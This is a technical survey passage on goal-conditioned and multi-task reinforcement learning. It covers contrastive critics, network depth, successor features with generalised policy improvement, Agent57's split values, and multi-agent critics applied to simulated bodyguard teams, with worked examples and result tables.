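A contrastive critic learns which states tend to follow an action. Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, showed that this is enough to recover a value function. The connection is the discounted probability of a future state:

p(g | s, a) = (1 − γ) · ( P(s₁ = g) + γ · P(s₂ = g) + γ² · P(s₃ = g) + … )

Here P(s₁ = g) is the probability that the agent is at g one step after taking action a in state s, P(s₂ = g) the probability after two steps, and so on. With γ = 0.9, p(g | s, a) is the probability that the agent would be at g when it stopped, if it had a 10% chance of stopping after each step.

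Now suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 every time it arrives at g or stays there, and the episode continues. The value is the same sum without the factor in front:

Q(s, a, g) = P(s₁ = g) + γ · P(s₂ = g) + γ² · P(s₃ = g) + … = p(g | s, a) / (1 − γ)

The value is therefore the discounted probability times a constant, which is 10 when γ = 0.9. For an agent that takes the shortest route and stays at its goal, this probability is 1 from A to B and 0.43 from B to A. These are the door values, 0.9 and 0.39, divided by 0.9.

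The critic learns this probability by telling real futures from random ones:

1. The program picks a recorded state s and action a.
2. It draws a random number of steps, with larger numbers less likely in proportion to the discount, and takes the state that many steps later in the same recording. This is a real future.
3. It also takes states from random points in the data as false futures.
4. It trains a score f(s, a, g) = φ(s, a) · ψ(g) to be high for real futures and low for false ones.
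5. It trains the policy to choose the action with the highest score for its goal.

Real futures equal to g appear with frequency p(g | s, a), and false ones with frequency p(g), the share of g in the data as a whole. The best possible score is the logarithm of the ratio between them:

f(s, a, g) = log( p(g | s, a) / p(g) )

Suppose the agent in the button example stays wherever it lands, and G makes up 2% of all recorded states. The ratio is 0.1 / 0.02 = 5, and multiplying it by 0.02 gives the correct probability of 10%. The agent can skip this multiplication because p(g) is the same for every action and doesn't affect which one scores highest. Presses that end in the pit also count as real futures, so this critic avoids the bias of relabelled Q-learning.

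The training targets are recorded facts rather than the network's own estimates, so an error in one value can't spread to the targets for others. Eysenbach and colleagues could therefore leave out the slowly changing copy of the network that is used to stabilise bootstrapping. The form also passes the door test because φ and ψ are separate networks.

The method no longer estimates optimal values directly, because the critic learns where the agent went rather than where it could have gone. If the recorded agents usually wandered for 30 steps before returning from B to A, the critic learns that A is far from B, even though nine steps are enough. It also mixes experience from all goals, including attempts where the agent was heading elsewhere. The usual remedy is to improve the policy, collect new data and repeat. Eysenbach and colleagues proved that each round brings approximate improvement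 if the program discards examples in which the intended goal strongly influenced the route. In practice this filter could reduce performance, so they left it out of their main experiments.

The drawback was clear in MountainCar, where all the data came from random driving. The contrastive critic scored 53.8 for the nine goals, and its values resembled those of the random driver. A quasimetric network raised the score to 72.3, still below the 85.6 of the method that estimates optimal values. *Learning Temporal Distances* (2024) further developed this combination of contrastive training and quasimetric distance.

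With better data, the contrastive critic can compete with bootstrapping. When combined with some copying of the recorded actions, it had the highest success rate in five of six ant maze tasks with recorded data. In the two tasks with the largest maze, it succeeded in 49% and 54% of attempts, compared with 40% and 48% for the best bootstrapping method. But that method did not relabel goals, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of bootstrapping.

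### How far larger networks help

Most agents in this field use networks of two to five layers. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained contrastive agents with up to 1,024 layers. Such deep networks are hard to train, so the researchers added shortcuts between layers and kept the size of each layer's outputs in a steady range. The agents collected their own data in simulation. The table shows how many of the 1,000 steps in an episode the agents spent near the goal.

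| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot arm pushing an object (easy)** | 308 | 762 |
| **Ant in the "hardest" maze** | 215 | 387 |
| **Ant in a big maze** | 61 | 441 |
| **Humanoid without a maze** | 13 | 649 |
| **Humanoid in a big maze** | 0.06 | 59 |

In the last task, performance rose by a factor of about 1,000, but only because the agent with the small network hardly ever reached the goal. With the larger network, it still spent only 6% of its time there. Performance often improved in jumps. For example, a humanoid with a four-layer network threw itself towards the goal, while one with 16 layers walked. In one humanoid maze, performance continued to improve up to 1,024 layers in the critic.

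In three tasks, doubling the depth from four to eight layers helped more than making each of the four layers eight times as wide. The extra depth seems to let the network learn structure that its form doesn't provide. In a maze where the ant first has to move away from the goal, the four-layer critic's values followed the straight-line distance to the goal even though a wall was in the way, while the 64-layer critic's values followed the corridor.

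A deep network also needs good data. In another experiment, one agent collected data for two learners, one with a deep network and one with a shallow network. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collecting agent was also deep, but both did badly when the collecting agent was shallow, because its data covered too little of the environment.

Greater depth did not help every method or setting. The bootstrapping methods in the comparison stopped improving at four layers. When trained on fixed recordings, deeper contrastive agents did much worse in two of three environments and slightly better in the third. Quasimetric networks benefited in some tasks, but one did poorly in a long ant maze. Depth also lengthens training. The humanoid without a maze took 11 hours to train with 64 layers, compared with an hour and a half with four.

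*Survival Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still described contrastive learning as the main goal-conditioned method that improves consistently with depth. Other work from that year reached similar results with much smaller networks. *Three Steps at a Time* (2026) gave the critic a sequence of three actions instead of one, and two layers did about as well in the "hardest" ant maze as 16 in the standard version. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) added a signal that tells the agent when it has failed, for example by falling over. With this signal, eight layers matched or beat 64 without it on every task compared. Many of the standard agents had reached their goals but could not stay there safely. Both papers found that adding more layers improved results further. *ANCRe* (2026) found that networks with the usual shortcut connections leave much of their depth unused, and that rearranging the connections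 between layers makes better use of it.

### Matching the form to the task

No form works best on every task. In the experiments of Park, Mann and Levine, goal embeddings from a dot product gave an average success rate of 42% over 13 tasks, compared with 38% for embeddings from a symmetric distance. The dot product did much better when the robot arm had to move a single cube (90% compared with 66%), but the symmetric distance did better in the scene with everyday objects (82% compared with 71%). *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found that a distance helps the network learn values on only some tasks.

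*World-Model Policy Arbiter for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses different forms of value function for different tasks within one system. In mazes and in tasks with cubes and everyday objects, it measures progress by the distance between embeddings. For button puzzles, it uses a value function without geometric structure, because boards that are close in the embedding may be many presses apart.

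Straight-line distances are a poor fit for such puzzles, as a small example shows. Suppose pressing button 1 turns board X into board P, pressing button 2 turns it into board Q, and pressing both turns it into board Y, with no quicker way between any of them. P and Q are then each one press from X and one press from Y, while X and Y are two presses apart. If the straight-line distance between embeddings has to equal the number of presses, P and Q must both lie exactly halfway between X and Y. They would then have the same embedding, although they are two presses apart. Pressing a button again undoes its effect, so the true distances are symmetric and obey the triangle inequality, but straight-line distances still can't represent them.

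## Describing tasks by reward weights: successor features

Most of the goals so far have been states to reach. A task can also be a set of preferences, such as wanting coffee a lot and food a little. If the reward is a weighted sum of a few known events, an agent can calculate how well each behaviour it already knows would do on a new task without further learning.

### Separating the behaviour from the task

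Let φ(s, a, s′) be a short list of numbers, called *features*, that describe what happens in a transition. One feature might be 1 when the agent picks up coffee and 0 otherwise, and another might do the same for food. (In earlier sections, φ and ψ stood for embeddings. Here they have a different meaning.) A task is a list of weights w, one for each feature, and the reward is their dot product:

r(s, a, s′) = φ(s, a, s′) · w

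With w = (1, 0.5), coffee earns 1 and food earns 0.5. A negative weight gives the agent a reason to avoid a feature. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a manufacturer whose production line stays the same while prices change. The goods are the features and the prices are the weights. In principle, any reward function can be written in this form, because the reward itself can serve as a feature, but the form saves work only when a few features cover many tasks.

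If the agent follows a policy π, and φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on are the features of its successive transitions, the value is

Q(s, a) = E[ φ₁ · w + γ · φ₂ · w + γ² · φ₃ · w + … ]

The weights are the same at every step, so they can move outside the average:

Q(s, a) = E[ φ₁ + γ · φ₂ + γ² · φ₃ + … ] · w = ψ(s, a) · w

The numbers in ψ(s, a) are the *successor features* of the policy. Each is the expected discounted sum of one feature. They depend on the environment and the policy, but not on the weights, so they remain correct when the task changes.

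Each successor feature is a value function for a task that rewards only that feature. In Horde's terms, there is one demon per feature, and all of them evaluate the same policy. The agent can therefore learn ψ by bootstrapping, with the features in place of the reward:

ψ(s, a) ← (1 − α) · ψ(s, a) + α · ( φ(s, a, s′) + γ · ψ(s′, π(s′)) )

Barreto and colleagues built on Peter Dayan's *successor representation* of 1993, which has one feature for every state. With those features, a weight of 1 on c3 and 0 everywhere else describes the goal c3. Unlike the goals used earlier, the tasks here all share the same discount, so arriving at c3 can't end the episode for one task and not for another.

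For an example with two features, put coffee at a3 and food at c3 in the nine-square grid. The agent starts at a1 and can pick up each item once. It has stored two policies:

- "Coffee only" fetches the coffee in two steps and then stands still. It is a best policy for the weights (1, 0).
- "Food first" fetches the food in four steps and then goes back for the coffee, which it reaches on the tenth step. It is the best policy for the weights (0.4, 1).

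With γ = 0.9, and the first step's reward counting in full, the successor features at a1 are (0.9, 0) for "coffee only" and (0.387, 0.729) for "food first". Now the weights change to (1, 0.5). The two policies score

0.9 × 1 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.90

0.387 × 1 + 0.729 × 0.5 = 0.75

so "coffee only" is the better of the two. The agent can work this out without taking a step.

### Generalised policy improvement

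The agent could now follow "coffee only" until the end of the episode. Barreto and colleagues proposed comparing the policies again in every state, a method they call *generalised policy improvement*. The agent scores each possible action under each stored policy and takes the action with the highest score:

π(s) = the action a with the highest value of max over i of ψᵢ(s, a) · w

For the weights (1, 0.5), the agent first goes to the coffee. Once it has the coffee, "coffee only" scores 0 because that policy would earn nothing more. The food is six steps away, so "food first" scores 0.30, and the agent goes there next. The agent's total is 1.14, more than either stored policy earns alone. The table gives the results for this task and two others.

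| Weights (coffee, food) | Coffee only | Food first | Generalised policy improvement | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **(1, 0.5)** | 0.90 | 0.75 | 1.14 | 1.14 |
| **(1, 1)** | 0.90 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.38 |
| **(1, −1)** | 0.90 | −0.34 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

In the second task, the method fails to choose the best plan, which is to fetch the coffee and then the food. It calculates each score as if the agent will follow a single stored policy after the next step. Neither stored policy collects the items in that order, so the agent underestimates the plan and goes for the food first.

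That same assumption explains why the method is safe. If the agent can switch again later, it can only do better than the score predicts. Barreto and colleagues proved that, with exact values, the combined policy is at least as good as every stored policy from every state. If the estimated values are wrong by up to ε, the guarantee weakens to

Q(s, a) ≥ max over i of Qᵢ(s, a) − 2ε / (1 − γ)

where Q is the true value of the combined policy and Qᵢ that of stored policy i. With γ = 0.9, the combined policy can be worse than the best stored one by up to 20 times the largest error. The penalty is the same when an agent improves on a single policy in the ordinary way.

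A second theorem compares the result with the best possible policy. If each stored policy is optimal for its own weights wⱼ, then

loss ≤ 2 / (1 − γ) · ( φ_max · min over j of ‖w − wⱼ‖ + ε )

where φ_max is the greatest length of a feature vector. In the example with weights (1, 1), the nearest stored task is (0.4, 1), at a distance of 0.6. With exact values, the theorem therefore limits the loss to 20 × 0.6 = 12, while the actual loss is 0.26. The bound is much too loose to predict performance, but it gives a reason to store policies for widely spread tasks. Barreto and colleagues suggest keeping a new policy only if its weights are far enough from those of the policies already stored. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) extended the guarantees to tasks whose rewards the features can't reproduce exactly.

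Barreto and colleagues tested the method in a simulated space with four rooms, where an agent picked up objects of three kinds on its way to a goal. The rewards for the objects changed every 20,000 steps, giving 250 tasks in a row, and the agent had to learn each new set of weights from the rewards it received. On average, it collected more than twice as much reward as an agent that reused its old policies in a different way, which collected about twice as much as ordinary Q-learning. In a second test, a simulated robot arm trained on four of 12 target positions and improved on the other eight at the same time. However, the features were the distances to all 12 targets, so the experimenters had already built the eight test targets into the features.

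### Interpolating values or recombining behaviours

A UVFA can also take the weights w as its goal input and interpolate between the tasks it has learned. This works well if small changes in the weights cause only small changes in the values. Successor features don't depend on this smoothness and work even when stored in a table, but generalised policy improvement can only recombine behaviours that the agent already has.

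Borsa and colleagues illustrate the second limit with a traveller who likes coffee and food and knows the best café and the best restaurant. Five other places offer both in different proportions, but finding them takes some effort. An agent trained separately on "only coffee" and "only food" stores two policies, and neither ever searches. Generalised policy improvement therefore never searches either, although searching is worth the effort for most mixed preferences. A UVFA trained on the same two tasks did slightly better, but it had only two tasks to interpolate between.

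Their *universal successor features approximator* (USFA) combines the two methods. It is a single network that computes successor features for many policies:

Q(s, a, z, w) = ψ(s, a, z) · w

Here w is the task, and z identifies a policy by the task weights for which it is best. A UVFA uses one input for both, but a USFA separates them, so the agent can estimate how well the policy for one task would do on another. To act on a new task w, the agent chooses a set of candidate policies and applies generalised policy improvement to them. If the only candidate is z = w, the agent relies on the network's interpolation, as with a UVFA. If the candidates are the policies for the training tasks, this is the method of Barreto and colleagues. The set can also include both, or any other policies.

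The error bound shows that this choice is a tradeoff between distance from the new task and accuracy of the successor features. The candidate z = w is at distance zero, but its successor features may be inaccurate because the network has never trained on it. The training policies are further away, but the network estimates their successor features more accurately.

Training can cover policies for tasks the agent has never pursued. The update for ψ(s, a, z) needs only the recorded features and the action the policy z would take next, so the program can draw z at random and learn about it off-policy. In the traveller example, the agent still had only two training tasks, but the program also updated policies for random mixtures of preferences, and the USFA soon came close to the best possible result.

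Borsa and colleagues also tested a larger problem, in which the agent collected televisions, balls, hats and balloons in a three-dimensional room seen from its own viewpoint. Each of the four training tasks rewarded one kind of object. The agents were then tested, without further learning, on tasks with new weights, some of them negative. All the agents, including two plain UVFAs, did fairly well, but the USFAs did considerably better. They did best when the candidates included the four training policies. Adding the policy for the new task sometimes made the results worse, particularly with negative weights, probably because the successor features for that policy were inaccurate. When training drew z from a wider range, the policy for the new task did nearly as well as the training policies. In *UneVEn*, Gupta, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) extended USFAs to teams of agents.

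### Agent57: separate values for points and novelty

Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, used a similar split for a different purpose. Their agent played 57 Atari video games, a standard test at the time. In some of these games a player may need hundreds of actions to score the first point, so the agent also received a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. Its total reward was

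r = r_game + β · r_novelty

This is a weighted sum of two features with the weights (1, β). Agent57 learned 32 policies with different values of β and different discounts. Some cared only about points, while others explored much more. An earlier agent, Never Give Up, had estimated the total value for all its settings with one network, which sometimes failed even in simple environments. Agent57 used two networks:

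Q(s, a, j) = Q_game(s, a, j) + βⱼ · Q_novelty(s, a, j)

The input j identifies the setting. Each network learned from its own reward, but both evaluated the same policy, which takes the action with the highest total value. In USFA terms, z and w always matched, so Agent57 never evaluated one setting's policy with another setting's weights.

Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues showed that the split doesn't change what the agent is trying to learn. It helps in practice because the two rewards can differ greatly in size, frequency and noise, and each network can adapt to one of them. The researchers demonstrated this in an empty room of 15 by 15 squares with one coin, where picking up the coin gave a point and ended the episode. The best policy for points goes straight to the coin, while the best policy for novelty avoids it and visits every other square. As the researchers increased the novelty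 reward, the single network increasingly failed to learn the direct route, while the separate networks did much better. The game Surround has a similar conflict, because trapping the opponent sends the player back to the start. Never Give Up played it no better than a random player, but played nearly perfectly with separate networks. On ten particularly hard games, removing the split from Agent57 lowered its average performance by more than 20%.

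In 2020 Agent57 became the first learning agent to beat the standard human benchmark in all 57 Atari games. It succeeded partly because a mechanism selected, for each episode, the setting likely to bring the most points. The agent passed the benchmark in 51 games within five billion frames, but needed 78 billion for Skiing. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) presented a successor that needed far less experience. In Alien, the successor scored about 41,000 points after 200 million frames, while Agent57 scored 3,100 after a billion and reached 253,000 only after 90 billion.

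### When nobody has chosen the features

In these examples, a person decided in advance which events matter. *Fast Task Inference with Variational Intrinsic Successor Features* (2019) listed where the features come from as one of two fundamental questions for the approach. Barreto and colleagues had already tried to learn them from the rewards of the first 20 tasks in the four rooms. Agents with these learned features reached good performance sooner than agents with the exact ones. This may be because the learned features varied throughout the rooms, which gave the agent more to learn from than the exact features, which are zero almost everywhere.

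Ma, Wen and Bengio (2018), in *Universal Successor Representations for Transfer Reinforcement Learning*, learned features without rewards. They trained a network to compress a picture of the agent's position into a few numbers and reconstruct the picture from them. A second network computed the weights from a picture of the goal. In a grid with four rooms, training on 20 goals prepared the agent for 16 new goals about as well as training on 40. With further training on the new goals, the agent learned them considerably faster than one that started from scratch. An agent first trained on only one goal, however, learned them more slowly than one that started from scratch.

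Features that help to reconstruct a picture may be poor at describing rewards, so current methods learn features from transitions without rewards in many other ways. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) lists contrastive learning, low-rank decompositions and the prediction of future features, among others. When someone later specifies a reward, the agent uses linear regression on a sample of states and their rewards to find the weights w for which φ · w comes closest to those rewards. It then follows the policy it has already learned for that w. Most of these methods learn the features first and the successor features separately, but *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that *forward-backward representations* learn both together.

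*TD-JEPA* (Bagatella, Pirotta and colleagues, 2025) also learns both together, by making the features predict each other over long periods. One network computes features of each state, and another predicts their discounted sum under each policy z. Features that were always zero would be perfectly predictable but useless, so the training keeps the feature vectors from shrinking and pushes those of different states towards right angles with each other.

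The TD-JEPA paper compares its method with seven other ways of learning features, on 65 tasks in which simulated robots walked, navigated mazes or moved objects. In the walking and simple navigation tasks, TD-JEPA scored 629 out of 1,000 from camera images, compared with 582 for the next best method. With direct measurements of the robot's position and joints, the gap between the best two methods was smaller, at 661 and 648. In the OGBench tasks, TD-JEPA roughly tied with the best alternative on average but did much worse on some tasks. From direct measurements, it moved a single cube to its target in 34% of attempts, compared with 79% for another method. With two cubes, its success rate was 4%, compared with 20% for the best method. Further training on a specific task improved the agent quickly, so the learned features can still be a useful starting point when the agent performs poorly at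 first.

Regression always returns some weights, even if no weighted sum of the features comes close to the desired reward. In that case, the agent pursues a different task from the one intended. Ollivier (2025), in *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, asked which features would minimise this harm if nothing is known about future tasks. The same features turned out to be best for three kinds of task: reaching a random state, collecting random rewards spread everywhere, and collecting a few scattered rewards. If the agent values distant rewards almost as much as immediate ones, the best features capture broad differences between regions and leave out local detail. The proof assumes that the agent stays close to a given reference policy, and Ollivier leaves open how to learn these features in practice.

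Even perfect features don't help if the environment itself changes, because ψ describes what a policy leads to under the old transition probabilities. Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Successor Features*, address this by describing the transition probabilities with weights as well. A second list of weights p could stand for the strength of the wind, for example, and the value becomes

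Q = p · τ(s, a, z, q) · w

where τ is a table of numbers that a network computes, and z and q are the reward and transition weights for which the policy is best. If p differs from q, the formula applies the new probabilities only to the first step and the old ones after that. Nikulski and colleagues proved a version of the guarantee in which the possible loss grows with the difference between p and q. In a grid with new combinations of rewards and transition probabilities, their method reached a policy accuracy of 93.6%, compared with 86.7% for a USFA. A version that trained only on changes in the transition probabilities reached 91.3%, so most of the gain in this test came from practice with different dynamics.

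## Several learners: adding the task to each agent's critic

When N agents learn in the same environment, the next state depends on what all of them do. If aᵢ is the action of agent i, the list (a₁, …, a_N) is the *joint action*, and the transition probabilities become P(s′ | s, a₁, …, a_N). With four actions each, four agents have 256 joint actions, and ten agents have more than a million.

An agent in a group usually sees only part of the state. Its *observation* oᵢ might include the people near it but not those behind a wall. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, recommends policies that use the agent's whole history of observations and actions, because the latest observation may lack something the agent saw earlier. Many methods, including those in this section, use only the latest observation.

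Agents may also share one reward, which makes them a cooperative team. If each agent instead has its own reward rᵢ, their interests may coincide, conflict or do some of each.

The most troublesome change is that each agent is part of the other agents' environment. If the others have fixed policies, an agent can treat them like any other part of the environment and faces an ordinary single-agent learning problem. But if the others are learning too, the same action in the same state may lead to a different state later, as their policies change. Researchers call such an environment *nonstationary*. Amato notes that Q-learning may then fail to converge, although agents that ignore the problem and learn separately sometimes do well.

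### Two agents at a doorway

The nine-square grid can show how this affects a value function. Agent A stands on b2 and agent B on c1. Both have a1 as their goal, so both must first step onto b1, in front of the doorway. If they try to enter the same square at once, neither moves. An agent may enter a square as the other leaves it, and each agent leaves the grid when it reaches a1. As before, the reward for reaching the goal is 1, and γ = 0.9.

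The value for A depends on what both agents do:

| | B goes at once | B lets A go first |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes at once** | 0 | 0.9 |
| **A waits one step, then goes** | 0.81 | 0.81 |

If both agents insist on going, they block each other forever. If B is pushy, A's best first action is to wait, and the best value it can achieve is 0.81. If B is polite, A's best first action is to go, and it can achieve 0.9. Both agents' positions and A's goal are the same in every case, so V(s, g) is not well defined until we fix B's policy. With a single agent, "the best policy for goal g" was enough to determine a value, but here A's best policy depends on B's.

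A shared reward solves part of this problem. If the team receives the sum of both rewards, its best possible value is well defined, at 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71, whichever agent goes first. But each agent still needs to know which order the other intends to follow, and separate Q-values don't provide that information.

If the rewards are separate, "A first" and "B first" are both *Nash equilibria*, meaning neither agent can gain by changing only its own policy. In *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, Hu and Wellman (2003) had agents learn values for joint actions on the assumption that everyone would play an equilibrium from then on. Learning always converged in a grid game with only one set of equilibrium values, but sometimes failed to converge in another with three different sets.

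A UVFA for several agents thus has to account for the other agents' policies as well as the goal. Its designer must also choose what the goal input describes. The input can be a label for the scenario the whole team is in, which this section covers. It can also be each agent's own goal, a vector that describes a task, or a single goal for the team.

### Centralised training, decentralised execution

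Agents often train in a simulator, where a program has access to everything, and must later act on their own. *Centralised training with decentralised execution* uses this access during training, when the learning algorithm may draw on all the agents' observations and actions. Afterwards, each agent chooses its actions from its own observations. Amato's companion text, *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024), traces the idea to research on team decisions in the 1950s and describes it as vague, since nobody seems to have defined it formally. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) nevertheless calls it the dominant approach for cooperative agents.

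Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, developed a widely copied version called MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient). Each agent i has two networks:

- a policy, aᵢ = πᵢ(oᵢ), which sees only the agent's own observation
- a critic, Qᵢ(s, a₁, …, a_N), which sees the actions of all the agents and, in the simplest case, all their observations, written here as s

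The agent needs the separate policy because the critic requires the other agents' observations and actions, which the agent no longer has access to when it acts.

The critic learns by bootstrapping, with the target

y = rᵢ + γ · Qᵢ(s′, a₁′, …, a_N′), where aₖ′ = πₖ(oₖ′) for every agent k

In practice, slowly changing copies of the critic and policies supply this target. The policy then follows the critic uphill:

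∇Jᵢ = E[ ∇πᵢ(oᵢ) · ∇Qᵢ(s, a₁, …, a_N) ]

Here Jᵢ is agent i's expected total reward. The first factor measures how the agent's action changes with the policy's parameters, and the second measures how the value changes with agent i's action when the others' recorded actions are held fixed. This requires continuous actions, such as the force with which a robot pushes off.

The critic's extra inputs keep old experience useful. Suppose agent A learns on its own and tries to move south from b2, but stays in place because agent B is trying to enter the same square. A stores only its own action and the result, so the record is out of date if B later learns to give way. A replay buffer full of such records describes how other agents used to behave. MADDPG also stores B's action, so the record shows that neither agent moved when both tried to enter the square, which remains true whatever B learns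 later.

Knowing all the actions makes the environment's transitions stationary, as Lowe and colleagues conclude, but the values still change when the agents' policies do. If A always goes and B stops being pushy, the value for A of a first step in which both collide rises from 0 to 0.81, because the next attempt will now succeed. The critic estimates the value of the agents' current policies, as Amato points out, so it has to keep relearning as they change. The target helps because it takes the next actions from recent policies rather than from the old recordings.

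In one of the 2017 experiments, a "speaker" saw the colour of a target and a "listener" had to move to it. The listener saw three coloured landmarks but didn't know which was the target. When the agents learned separately, with any of several standard methods, the listener ignored the speaker and went to the middle of the landmarks. A likely reason is that a speaker who names the right colour still gets a poor reward when the listener moves the wrong way, so neither gets a consistent signal. With MADDPG, the listener reached the target in 84% of attempts.

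Coordination gets harder to learn as a group grows. Lowe and colleagues considered agents that each choose between two actions and earn a reward only if their choices match. They calculated that the chance of a single sample moving the policies in the right direction halves with every extra agent.

The target above requires the other agents' policies, which may be unavailable outside a simulator. When Lowe and colleagues had each agent learn approximate copies of those policies from the others' behaviour, the success rate in the speaker task was the same, even though the copies were imperfect. An agent may also learn to exploit the habits of one particular opponent. To prevent this, they gave each agent two or three policies and picked one at random for every episode. Agents trained this way beat agents with a single policy.

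According to the September 2026 edition of Amato's introduction, MADDPG is "no longer widely used" because newer methods often perform better. The most widely used method with a centralised critic is now some form of MAPPO, which limits how far each update can change a policy.

Theoretical results also give less reason to expect centralised critics to help. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that a centralised critic and one that uses only a single agent's history lead to the same policy update on average, and that the centralised critic's updates vary more. In the doorway example, a centralised critic's score for "A goes" depends heavily on what B did, while a critic that uses only A's history has already averaged over B's behaviour. In practice, the centralised critic may still be easier to keep up to date when the other agents change their policies,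 so neither kind is always better.

Giving a critic more information can even introduce a bias. In Amato's example, agents play a game with two doors, one of which hides a tiger. They can listen for it, but they sometimes mishear. A critic that receives the tiger's location, but not what the agents have heard, assigns the same value before and after they listen. Listening then appears to have no benefit, so the agents learn to open a door without listening first.

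### Adding the scenario

Sheikh and Bölöni combined MADDPG with the UVFA in *Emergence of Scenario-Appropriate Collaborative Behaviors for Teams of Robotic Bodyguards* (2019, first posted in 2018). They trained a team of simulated bodyguards to protect a VIP in different kinds of crowd. They had already used MADDPG to train bodyguards for a single scenario, a shopping mall, in *The Emergence of Complex Bodyguard Behavior Through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019). To cover several scenarios with one set of networks, they gave every policy and every critic an additional input g that identifies the scenario. They called the method *multi-agent universal policy gradient*, or MAUPG.

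The formulas barely change. Agent i now acts by aᵢ = πᵢ(oᵢ, g), and its policy follows

∇Jᵢ = E[ ∇πᵢ(oᵢ, g) · ∇Qᵢ(s, a₁, …, a_N, g) ]

The critic's target becomes

y = rᵢᵍ + γ · Qᵢ(s′, a₁′, …, a_N′, g), where aₖ′ = πₖ(oₖ′, g) for every agent k

and rᵢᵍ is the agent's reward in scenario g. As in MADDPG, the critics are needed only for training. The policies keep the input g afterwards, so someone has to tell the bodyguards which scenario they are in.

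A second paper, *Universal Policies to Learn Them All* (2019), gives the whole algorithm:

1. The bodyguards act for one episode in scenario g.
2. The program picks another scenario, k, at random.
3. It stores every transition of the episode twice, once with the label g and the reward for g, and once with the label k and the reward for k.
4. Each agent draws a batch of stored transitions and updates its critic and policy.
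5. The next episode takes place in scenario k.

Sheikh and Bölöni call the third step hindsight replay, after the relabelling method for single agents. But here the program picks k without looking at what happened, which avoids the over-optimism of hindsight relabelling. It causes a different problem, which the scenarios will illustrate.

### Bodyguards in four scenarios

Four bodyguards accompany the VIP through a flat, simulated space with ten bystanders. The VIP walks to a destination, and slows down or stops to avoid entering a bystander's personal space. Each bodyguard can push itself in any direction and send a short message to the others. It observes the nearest bystanders, the other bodyguards and their messages.

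The scenarios differ mainly in how the bystanders move:

- In "random landmarks", the program scatters 12 landmarks over the area, and the bystanders walk from one randomly chosen landmark to another.
- In "shopping mall", the 12 landmarks are shops in fixed places around the edge.
- In "street", the bystanders head for points outside the area and influence each other's direction, following a model from physics of how particles move in groups.
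- In "pie-in-the-face", the VIP walks along a red carpet. Most bystanders stay behind a line, but an unruly one crosses it and approaches the VIP.

A bystander poses a threat only when near the VIP and in plain view. The threat is the probability of a successful assault and falls exponentially with distance. Bodyguards reduce it by standing in the way. If two bystanders still pose threats of 0.2 and 0.1, the total threat at that moment is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28, the probability that at least one of them succeeds. The *cumulative residual threat* is the sum of these totals over the episode, so it can exceed 1.

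The reward has two parts. The first is the negative of the total threat, which is the same for all four bodyguards. The second is a penalty of 1 for any bodyguard that is too close to the VIP or too far away. Sheikh and Bölöni chose the weights of the two parts separately for each scenario.

They first trained a separate team for each scenario with MADDPG. In random landmarks and the shopping mall, these specialists left less than half as much threat as a hand-written method did, and in the street they left less than a ninth as much. In pie-in-the-face, both methods removed almost all the threat, which isn't surprising with four bodyguards for one attacker. Four other learning methods made hardly any progress in most of the scenarios.

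The next experiment tested each team of specialists in the other scenarios. The table shows the average threat over 100 episodes. Each row is a test scenario, and each column is a team, named after the scenario it trained in.

| Tested in | Landmarks team | Mall team | Street team | Pie team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Random landmarks** | 1.39 | 3.49 | 2.77 | 3.96 |
| **Shopping mall** | 1.80 | 1.57 | 2.00 | 3.24 |
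| **Street** | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 2.64 |
| **Pie-in-the-face** | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.00 |

In every scenario, the team trained for it does best. The team trained on pie-in-the-face does worst in scenarios other than its own. It leaves a threat of 3.96 in random landmarks, compared with 1.39 for the team trained there, presumably because it has only learned to stop one person.

Sheikh and Bölöni take the table as evidence that MADDPG fails to generalise across scenarios, but the first column is an exception. The team trained on random landmarks left only 15% more threat in the mall than the mall's specialists did, and came close to the best result in the other two scenarios. Its landmarks were placed at random, so it had trained with a wide range of crowds. Part of the failure in the other columns may therefore come from narrow training data rather than from MADDPG.

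### One shared set of policies or four specialist teams

The 2019 papers compare MAUPG with the specialists only in a chart. *Universal Policies to Learn Them All* says in its abstract that the universal policies work equally well, and later that they perform better. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Problems with Combined Individual and Team Reward*, Sheikh and Bölöni (2020) repeat the comparison with eight random seeds and give numbers. The first two columns below compare MADDPG specialists with MAUPG. The other two are for an improved method with separate critics for the team and the individual. Each score is the threat part of the reward, summed over an episode, so values closer to zero are better.

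| Scenario | Specialists, MADDPG | Shared, MAUPG | Specialists, separate critics | Shared, separate critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Random landmarks** | −7.67 | −5.02 | −4.43 | −3.91 |
| **Shopping mall** | −7.59 | −6.97 | −4.87 | −3.85 |
| **Street** | −3.43 | −3.97 | −2.13 | −2.54 |
| **Pie-in-the-face** | −0.12 | −0.12 | −0.07 | −0.07 |

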